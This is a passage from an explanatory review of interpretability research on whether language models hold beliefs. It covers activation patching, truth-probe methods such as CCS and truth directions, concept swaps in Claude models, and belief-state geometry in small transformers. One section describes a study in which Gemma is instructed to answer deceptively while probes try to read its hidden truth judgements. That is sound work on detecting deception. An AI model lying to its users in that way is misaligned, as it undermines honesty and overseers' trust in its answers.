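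One experiment used an image of two objects, A and B, and the same image with B removed. Copying A's activation at a middle layer from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the network's count from 1 to 2, even though A looks the same in both images. Copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. Linear probes at these layers recovered the count only poorly from the patches that contained objects. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate on those patches, but copying the patches' activations no longer changed the answer. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token starting in the middle layers, but copying its activation changed the answer only in the final layers.

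A's middle-layer activation must contain some information about B, since B is the only difference between the two images. The probes missed this information, which may not have been an exact count. In another test, Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's activation from an image of three objects into an image with just the rectangle, and the network answered 2, not 3. A probe trained to recover the exact total would do badly on a state that represents something like "there are others". The edits change the answer in a direction that fits this interpretation, though only in this one task. When a probe fails to find a belief, it may only mean that the researcher was looking for the wrong content.

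### What a truth probe reads and what the model uses

Even when a probe's direction affects the model's answer, much of what the probe reads may have no effect on it. Tiwari and colleagues examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model true and false statements and instructed it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation at layer 20 into 16,384 features.

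They ranked the features in two ways. One ranking measured how closely each feature's direction d aligns with the probe's direction w, using the size of the dot product w·d. The other measured how sensitive the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False" was to small changes in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would produce fewer than one. The researchers then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer changed:

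| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's own output |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Chosen at random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

So the features most important for the probe's predictions had less effect on the model's answers. The gap was smaller when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, the features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, and a set high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5%.

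The problem was partly that the features were chosen by alignment alone, which ignores how active a feature is. A feature that is never active contributes nothing to the probe or the model. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by both alignment and activity, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the probe's whole direction (about 18%). A probe can therefore help locate what a model uses, as long as researchers check the result with an edit.

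It is less clear that the answers changed as they should if these features represent truth. In a run on 800 statements, removing 16 of the features that were high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". If the features mark a statement as true and the model is trying to lie, removing them should produce more "True" answers. But the model wasn't reliably lying. Before the edit, it answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, and 40% of its answers were correct, so it is unclear which way the answers should have moved. The experiment shows that these features affect the answers much more than random features do, but it doesn't establish whether the model uses them to mark statements as true.

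### Replacing Texas with California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a state serves as a step in reasoning, which none of these experiments do. It uses Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have first derived that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have produced "Austin" directly from "Dallas" and "capital", since the three words often occur together.

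Researchers built a second network that imitates Claude's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, many of which people can interpret, and traced which features raised which others. Features for Dallas raised features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", raised features for saying "Austin". Features for Dallas also raised the "Austin" features directly.

Findings about the imitation may not hold for Claude, so the researchers also edited Claude's own activations. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital led it to output words that weren't capitals. The researchers then found features for California by giving the model the same prompt about Oakland. When they switched these on and suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

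The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so a model that relied only on the shortcut should still have answered "Austin". Instead, when the researchers added California at an intermediate step, the model answered with California's capital. This is good evidence that the model uses the representation in a way that fits its content.

Three limitations weigh against a stronger conclusion. The features for California might have contained some information about Sacramento. The method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues have tried, and they chose to present successes. Each edit tested only one kind of question. If an edit made the model represent Dallas as being in California, it should also change the model's answers about the governor of Dallas's state or the time there.

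### One state for many questions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), directly tests whether one state can serve many tasks. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. The researchers looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

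They started by estimating, for each layer, how a small change to an activation affects the final activations at the same position and later ones. They averaged this over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is an activation at a given layer, and J is a matrix that approximates the effect of all the layers above it. Multiplying J by the model's output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation with a large component along the "France" direction tends, on average across texts, to make the model output "France" at some point, though it may not do so in the current text. Zahedi and colleagues used these directions when they replaced France with Japan.

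Gurnee and colleagues swap two concepts by measuring how much of each concept's direction the activation contains and exchanging the two amounts. If "France" were the direction (1, 0, 0) and "China" were (0, 1, 0), the swap would turn the activation (3, 0.5, 2) into (0.5, 3, 2), leaving the last number unchanged.

They first applied this to questions like the one about Dallas. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The word "spider" does not appear in the prompt, but its direction is prominent in the middle layers. When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer became 6. Across 50 such prompts, the new answer ranked first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

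Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model represents the animal first and uses it to compute the number. If the "ant" direction only contained some of the "6" direction, a possibility that also arises with California and Sacramento, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The same paper compares what a probe finds with what the model uses. For each unspoken step, such as the country in a question that doesn't name it, the researchers built a probe direction without using J. They averaged the activations over prompts that imply that country in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the countries and other unspoken steps. They split this direction into a part made from at most 25 of the word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance.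 On 90 prompts, swapping the word part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, against 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the word directions for the step fixed, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%. Most of what this probe picked up therefore made little difference to the answer, and the probe's effect came mainly through the small part made from word directions.

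Gurnee and colleagues tested how widely the model can use one state by making the same swap in prompts with different questions. For example, after they swapped France with China, the model's answer should become Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. They tested countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category and 12 swapped pairs for each question. The predicted answer was the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

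A success rate of about half is well above chance, and most of the failures occurred where the original concept's direction was weak to begin with. Countries worked best and number words worst. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may do simple arithmetic without these directions, or that the directions for number words may not match how it represents small numbers. Either way, the success with countries shows that different parts of the model can use one state for different purposes, although that state represents a country rather than a claim about one.

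A test with foreign-language passages comes closer to a claim. The model read a passage in Spanish that never mentioned which language it was in, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. The effect depended on the task:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
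| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

In eight passages, the swap almost always changed the answers to the first four kinds of question to match, but it hardly affected how the model continued the passage or spotted the inserted sentence. The direction for the language's name was readable about equally often in every task, so the same information can be present in all of them and affect only some. This is a better example of unused information than a wrong answer is, because the same edit does change the answers in other tasks. However, the passage itself was not edited, so the model could still have worked out the language again from the text when continuing it.

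After the swap, the model calls the passage French but continues it in Spanish. A dispositionalist might say that the model is in between believing the passage is French and not believing it. A representationalist could say that it falsely believes the passage is French and writes Spanish through a separate mechanism that doesn't use this belief. Similarly, a person can follow the grammar of her native language perfectly while sincerely stating a rule that she constantly breaks. The swap doesn't settle which description is right, but it shows that a state representing something about the passage affects several quite different answers in ways that fit its content. This is use across many tasks, in the sense introduced with the example of the Louvre's closing day.

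The researchers also removed the ten most prominent word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well on multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative, but it did much worse at translation, analogies and questions that required an unstated intermediate step. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, as we would expect if the written text can hold intermediate results that would otherwise have to stay in the activations.

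Gurnee and colleagues chose these directions for their influence on words, so it isn't surprising that editing them changes what the model reports. It is more surprising that editing them also affects inference. The method finds only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary, and it lists words without showing which ones belong together. A model could therefore have many belief-like states that this method can't identify.

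### Combining two states

Two of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments come close to showing that a model combines a state with something else to reach a new conclusion. In one, the model had to give the first letter of the number of characters in a line of text. It answered "F" because the number was in the forties. When the researchers swapped numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, it answered "S". People rarely ask this question, so the model is unlikely to have memorised which letter goes with each line length. But the researchers changed only the number, not the operation of taking its first letter.

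In the other experiment, the model saw a series of choices between A and B, ending in A. After a happy outcome it chose A again, and after a sad one it switched to B. Swapping the directions for repeating and switching reversed both answers. This result would be expected if the model combines its strategy with its previous choice, but also if the "switch" directions just push it towards B. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by repeating the swap with a series that ends in B. If the model combines strategy and previous choice, installing "switch" should change its answer from B to A.

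Even if that worked, a strategy of switching is closer to an intention than to a belief. To show that a model combines two claims, researchers could ask it about an invented museum, so that the answer isn't already in its weights. The prompt would say that the museum is closed on the day after Monday and that Ben is in town only on the day before Wednesday. The model would have to say whether he can visit, without writing out any reasoning. The correct answer is no, because both days are Tuesday.

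The researchers would then swap "Tuesday" with "Monday" in the activations. Swapping them at every position would change both days, so they would have to edit the activations at one sentence's tokens at a time, starting from the earliest layer at which the day is readable. As a check, changing the museum's day should change the model's answer about when the museum closes but not about when Ben is in town. If the model combines the two days, changing either one alone should turn "no" into "yes", as with the Louvre. On the prompts where each edit alone does this, making both edits together should bring back "no".

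## Whether models represent truth in a general way

Suppose a model did combine the invented museum's closing day with the day of Ben's visit, and we then add this sentence to the prompt: "An old guidebook wrongly claims that the museum is closed on Fridays." The model's activations may represent both claims about the museum, but to plan Ben's visit, the model has to rely on the claim about Tuesday and disregard the one about Friday. So besides representing the claims, the model needs what Herrmann and Levinstein look for, a mark that separates true claims from false ones and affects what the model does next.

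A model might represent truth differently for each subject, or in the same way for all claims. Most researchers have looked for a single representation, in the form of a truth direction.

### Probes with and without labels

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements they had labelled as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann report that the data consisted of 6,084 statements on six topics. Examples include "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). The probes were small neural networks that took the activations of OPT-6.7B, an early open model, as input. To check that a probe hadn't just learned about one subject, Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and a seventh topic, accuracy ranged from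 69% for chemical elements to 97% for capitals.

Labels are only available where people already know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. It answers each question both ways, so that "Are cats mammals?" produces one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". It then records the activation for each text and subtracts the average for all texts with the same ending, to remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. Finally, it trains a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, while keeping two penalties low:

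consistency loss = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))²

confidence loss = min(p(yes), p(no))²

Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. These add up to 1.1 when they should add up to 1, so the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Both losses are necessary, because a probe that always output 0.5 would have no consistency loss but a confidence loss of 0.25, and one that always output 0 would have no confidence loss but a consistency loss of 1. To answer the question, CCS averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which gives 0.85 here.

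The probe's outputs aren't the model's credences. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can lower its loss by outputting 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is. The losses also don't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, so the lowest possible score is 50%.

Averaged across ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for their bias towards particular answers, and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. CCS did worst on GPT-J, the only model of the same basic type as today's chatbots, where it was 61.7% accurate.

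Starting prompts with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model's activations still represented some correct answers that its outputs got wrong. However, Burns and colleagues found that correctly answered questions affected the model in much the same way, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, rather than the false answers.

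### Editing a statement's truth value

Neither method shows whether a model uses what the probe finds. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this on Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They first looked for where a model might store a statement's truth value. One prompt gave two labelled examples and then asked whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true or false. They replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Replacing activations at the city's name and at the end of the prompt affected the answer, as we would expect, but so did replacing them at the end of the statement, including at its full stop. The full stop is the same in both prompts, so the activation there probably contains information about the statement as a whole.

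To find a truth direction, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. If the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 0) for false ones, the direction would be (2, 1). Adding it to the activation for a false statement should make the model treat the statement as true, and subtracting it should do the reverse. They measured the effect of adding it by

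effect = (D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". As with Okamoto and Sarti's ratio, 0 means that the edit changed nothing. An effect of 1 would mean that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones.

Marks and Tegmark applied every direction to statements about Spanish words, such as the false "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", but learned the directions from other material:

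| Direction learned from | 13B model, false to true | 13B model, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B model, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negated statements | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Which number is larger | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about city locations made the models treat false translations as true and true ones as false. This is much better evidence of a general representation of truth than a probe's accuracy.

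The bottom row complicates these results, because Marks and Tegmark learned its direction from text that stated no facts and ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance on some sets of statements, yet edits along its direction were often nearly as effective as edits along the others. True statements about Spanish words are usually also likely text (the correlation was 0.95), so making the model treat a statement as likely may have been enough to make it treat the statement as true. Repeating the edits on negated statements about Spanish words would be a harder test, because true ones are usually less likely than false ones (the correlation was −0.89).

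Marks and Tegmark also tried directions from logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. These directions classified the Spanish statements about as well, but the one learned from cities had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19 in the 13B model. They explain that logistic regression tilts a direction to avoid interference from other features. The size of the edits may also have mattered. They made each edit just large enough for the probe to give the average false statement the same score as the average true one, so the edit was smaller when the probe's direction was at an angle to the difference between the averages.

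These edits were all tested on a single task, labelling a statement as "TRUE" or "FALSE". A direction that only prepared the model to say "TRUE" would pass the same tests. To show that the model uses the representation as a belief, the edits would also have to change what the model concludes from the statement.

### The trouble with "not"

A few months earlier, Levinstein and Herrmann had found that truth probes could fail when statements were negated. Azaria and Mitchell's data contained few negated statements, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer, were 37–41% accurate on the negated versions, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose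 to 53–60%.

A probe that ignored "not" would have been right about only 18% of the negated statements, because it would have misclassified the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. These probes evidently picked up a mix of truth and some property that "not" leaves unchanged. Marks and Tegmark suggest that one such property is close association. "Beijing" and "China" are as closely associated in the false statement "Beijing is not in China" as in the true statement "Beijing is in China".

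Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that truth takes up two directions in a model's activations. One is a general truth direction. Along the other, true and false statements swap sides when the statement is negated. A simplified equation shows what follows from this. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If g is the general direction and f is the one that flips, the part of the activation that concerns truth is

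h = t·g + t·s·f

True affirmative statements are then at g + f, and true negated ones are at g − f. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction g + f. Its score for a true negated statement is

(g + f)·(g − f) = |g|² − |f|²

If g has length 1 and f has length 2, the score is −3, so the probe classifies the true statement as false. If f has length 0.5 instead, the score is 0.75 and the probe classifies the statement correctly. If f and g have the same length, the score is zero and does not favor either label.

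The equation also explains why it helps to train on statements with their negations. The average of g + f and g − f is g, so f, the part that flips, cancels out. Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred better after such training. In Levinstein and Herrmann's second test, only about 3% of the training statements were negated, which may be one reason including negations helped so little.

Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in several families of models, and they report that two directions were still enough for statements with "and" or "or" and for statements in German. But they examined only one layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38% of the variation connected with truth, and the general direction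 for about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had used, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for more than the flipping direction.

Poulis and colleagues scored their probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the probe always ranks them backwards. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, it scored close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, then did well in the middle layers. The equation predicts this if g is shorter than f in the early layers and longer than f in the middle ones. The two directions therefore seem to be a stage in the model's processing, after which it represents truth in much the same way whether or not a statement is negated.

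### True or commonly believed

A probe that handles "not" correctly may still track something other than truth. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and for these, properties such as being commonly believed almost always coincide with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann add that mistakes in the labels could even favour a probe for such a property. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's data includes the statement that humans have five senses, which textbooks often repeat but which isn't clearly true. If it is labelled "true", a probe for what textbooks say will do better on it than a probe for truth.

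CCS avoids labels, but many properties besides truth satisfy its two conditions. If most people accept a claim, most people reject its negation, so a probe that detected common belief would also give the two sentences probabilities that add up to about 1. When Levinstein and Herrmann ran CCS on simple statements and their negations, the probes achieved very low losses but were only 50–57% accurate. At two of the three layers they report, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of at least 0.96 and negated ones at most 0.04, whether or not they were true. It had learned to detect the word "not", which occurs in exactly one sentence of each pair. Subtracting each group's average activation should have made this difficult for a linear probe, but these probes had a hidden layer and could use other differences between the two groups.

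Farquhar and colleagues (2023) make a related argument in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the problem in terms of which features stand out most. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts in a pair, their wording. CCS then relies on the next most prominent difference being what the model knows, but it could be something else. For example, suppose each question comes with a student's answer. One text in each pair agrees with the student and the other doesn't, so a direction for agreement with the student would satisfy both of CCS's conditions perfectly.

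A general truth direction may help a model predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The network first memorised individual facts in a few steps. Much later, it learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line. This improved its predictions, because a text that contains one false statement is likely to contain more.

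This would explain why the same mark might apply to very different subjects, since a text that is wrong about cities may also be wrong about plants. But it also suggests that the mark might track whether a statement belongs in a reliable text, rather than whether it is true. Popular misconceptions often appear in otherwise accurate texts, so the model could mark them as true. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements are too uncontroversial to distinguish truth from common belief. Testing the difference would require claims that most people accept but that the model rejects when asked carefully.

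### Why the newer results disagree

In June 2025, two papers reached almost opposite conclusions. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes on seven sets of questions, which covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes for similar sets, such as two collections of trivia questions, worked on each other. Most others transferred badly. The directions of most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper describes as nearly orthogonal. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

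Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They worked on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the probe failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported were due to the model rather than the probes.

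Probes trained on simple statements also transferred to trivia questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55% of one set of these questions correctly. A probe accepted about 80% of the model's answers, and 64% of those were right, which implies that only about 20% of the answers it rejected were right.

In April 2026, Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty of the statements. Some required one or two facts about cities. Others required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. The rest were sums with one, two or three operations. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums transferred well to a very different subject, scoring 0.96 on the simple statements about cities. But probes trained on those simple statements did badly on counting over longer lists. Even a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, compared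 with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five.

The three studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result:

| | Azizian and colleagues | Bao and colleagues | Poulis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe judges | The model's own answers | Mostly given statements | Given statements |
| Where it has to transfer | Between subjects and kinds of question | Negation, "and", "or", quiz questions | Negation, counting, arithmetic |
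| Models | Three small ones, up to 8B | Llama models from 7B to 70B | Llama and Gemma models from 2B to 9B |
| Layers | The last, and one three-quarters of the way up | One for each model, about 30–40% of the way up | All |

Azizian and colleagues' probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct, not whether the model believes it. If a model sincerely gives a wrong answer, a probe for belief should label that answer "true", but these probes were trained to label it "incorrect". They could also do well by detecting difficult questions, and questions in biology and arithmetic are difficult for different reasons. Their poor transfer between subjects is therefore little evidence about whether a model marks the claims it accepts in the same way on every subject.

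The low cosine similarities are also weaker evidence than they seem. Random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of the main model's activations, usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. If two probe directions each combined a shared part with an equally long part of their own, and all three parts were at right angles to one another, their cosine similarity would be 0.5. Another of the paper's results is harder to dismiss. Probes trained on six sets of questions together still did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that set, although combining the six should have strengthened any shared part.

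**Models and layers.** Bao and colleagues' main result may partly depend on their choice of layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, and in the instruction-trained version of the same model, Poulis and colleagues found the general and flipping directions about equally strong at that layer. The equation predicts that transfer to negated statements will be unreliable there, and transfer worked on four topics out of six. A few layers higher, it might have worked on all six. Similarly, Marks and Tegmark found that the truth directions for cities and negated cities in LLaMA-2-13B were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and aligned in later layers. So smaller models may represent truth consistently too, but at a relatively later layer. Size probably still matters, since Marks and Tegmark's directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were opposite in the 13B model and the same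 in the 70B one.

Bao and colleagues also set a low standard for success. They considered a probe successful if its AUROC was above 0.5, so a probe only slightly better than guessing would count.

A person who glances at "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" without doing the sum has no opinion on whether it is true. The same may be true of a small model that can't write out its working. Burns and colleagues noted that their method requires that a model can judge a statement and actually does so. Poulis and colleagues didn't check which statements their models could judge correctly when asked. Their result of 0.82 for lists of five cities suggests that the model had some information about the right answer, but the failures on harder statements may mostly show that the model hadn't clearly judged them true or false.

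Instructions could also affect how well probes transfer. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes trained on sums transferred better to statements about cities, perhaps because the question prompted the model to evaluate the statements. But for the simple statements about cities, the truth direction found with the question was almost at right angles to the one found without it. With the question, the probe reads the token just before the model's answer, so it may partly detect the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to output.

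Poulis and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2024) also found that probes trained on a single task transferred badly, but that probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred better. Azizian and colleagues combined at most seven. With so few datasets, a probe can rely on features that happen to predict correctness only in those datasets. Including negated statements in the training data made a similar difference on a smaller scale.

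### The evidence for one truth direction

The evidence for accuracy is good on simple facts. Bao and colleagues' probes scored 1.0 on statements about animals with the trained Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50–0.58 when the model's weights were random, so the probes weren't supplying the knowledge themselves. The evidence is much weaker for statements that require several steps of reasoning. But the accuracy standard only covers questions that a model ought to be able to answer, so the weaker results count against a truth direction only if the model can judge those statements without writing out the steps.

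On coherence, the early failure with "not" no longer seems typical of capable models, at least in their middle and later layers. Probes trained on single statements also transfer to statements joined by "and" and, less well on some topics, to statements joined by "or". But coherence also requires that probes give the same result when a statement is reworded, and the evidence for this is less favorable. According to Poulis and colleagues, Haller and colleagues (2025) found that truth probes become unreliable when a statement's wording differs too much from the wording they were trained on.

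Uniformity has the weakest support. One direction can separate true from false claims about cities, Spanish words and simple sums, but nobody has found one that does this for every kind of claim. Some of these limits needn't count against belief. Poulis and colleagues mention a 2026 proposal by Ying and colleagues that the boundaries lie between empirical, logical and fictional truth. We would want a model to represent "Frodo returned to the Shire" differently from "Paris is in France", because the first is true only in fiction and shouldn't guide real plans. A boundary between facts about cities and facts about medicine would be more troubling, since many conclusions depend on both.

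None of these studies used a model with more than 70 billion parameters or any of the leading models of 2026. If capability matters as much as Bao and colleagues think, newer models may do better on all three standards.

To show that a model has one general truth representation, researchers could learn a direction from plain statements about cities and then use it, without adjustment, on the invented museum. One prompt would state that the museum is open on Tuesdays, and another that it is closed. Both would add that Ben is in town only on a Tuesday and ask whether he can visit. If the direction marks claims as true, moving the statement about the museum towards "false" should change "yes" to "no" in the first prompt and "no" to "yes" in the second. As with the Louvre, a direction that only favoured one answer couldn't produce both changes. The same direction would also have to work for claims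 about medicine, arithmetic and computer code that the model can judge correctly. It would have to classify as false popular mistakes that the model doesn't share, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

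## What models infer and track while reading a prompt

In the museum prompt, the word "wrongly" marks the guidebook's claim as false. In most texts, readers have to work out for themselves whether the writer is reliable, joking or making things up. They do this gradually, and sometimes change their minds when they find new evidence. A model that predicts text has much the same task, so researchers have searched its activations for the estimates about the writer that it would need.

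### Why prediction can require a belief state

Suppose a text records only the tosses of a single coin. The coin is either A, which lands heads with probability 0.8, or B, which lands heads with probability 0.2, and both are equally likely at first. The text never identifies the coin, but the best prediction of the next toss depends on which one it is.

Coin A produces two heads in a row with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and coin B with probability 0.04. After two heads, the probability that the coin is A is therefore 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Statisticians call this the posterior probability. The predicted chance of a third head is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76. If the third toss is a tail, we multiply each coin's posterior by its chance of a tail, and the posterior for A falls to (0.94 × 0.2)/(0.94 × 0.2 + 0.06 × 0.8), or about 0.80.

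The numbers 0.80 and 0.20 make up a belief state, the probability distribution over hidden possibilities given the observations so far. Anyone who knows these numbers can predict just as well without remembering the tosses. For example, heads, heads, tails leads to the same belief state as a single head.

The source of a text can also change its hidden state as it goes along. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the general rule for updating on a new token x:

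η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Here η lists the probabilities of the hidden states. The entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the chance that a source in state i produces x and moves to state j. The 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the new values, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the coins, the matrix for heads has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal. Its other entries are zero because neither coin turns into the other.

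In the coin example, the chance of heads is 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the posterior for A, so the posterior and the prediction carry the same information. A probe for belief states that recovered p might therefore have found only the prediction, which the network has to compute anyway.

One of Shai and colleagues' examples distinguishes a belief state from a prediction of the next digit. A source repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit, and a reader joins at an unknown point. If the reader sees "01", the random digit must come next, followed by a 0. If the reader sees "10", either of those digits could be the random one. The next digit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after that is 0 with probability 1/4. Readers in these two cases should make the same prediction about the next digit but different predictions about the one after it, so they need different belief states.

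### Posteriors in small transformers

A transformer doesn't have to store a belief state, because attention gives it access to the earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from artificial sources to test whether they store one anyway. One source had three hidden states and produced the letters A, B and C. Each belief state consists of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, and corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For this source, the points form a fractal.

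A linear probe on the 64 numbers of the final-layer activation closely recovered the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when the researchers fitted the probe on 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe's outputs all fell near the centre of the triangle, so training the probe to produce the fractal was not enough by itself to make the fractal appear.

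In a harder case, the source produced two random digits and then a third that depended on both, and many different belief states implied the same next-token prediction. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network's activations therefore contained more information than its next-token prediction. However, the probe succeeded only when given the activations from all layers at once, and no single component of a transformer has access to all of them.

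Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses these representations to update. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues study how attention carries out the updating. In simple settings, they found intermediate states that form fractals similar but not identical to those of an ideal predictor, and they attribute the difference to the limits of the transformer's design.

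### A language model estimating a distribution

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) tests an existing small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, rather than a specially trained network. The researchers gave the model lists of numbers, such as "533,460,689,432", drawn at random from a normal distribution, or bell curve. The mean, μ, sets the curve's centre, and the standard deviation, σ, sets its width. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution.

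The researchers recorded the activations at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve. Varying the standard deviation produced a second curve, roughly at right angles to the first. Probes that distinguished two neighbouring means worked for nearby means but did worse for more distant ones, as one would expect if no single straight direction represented the mean.

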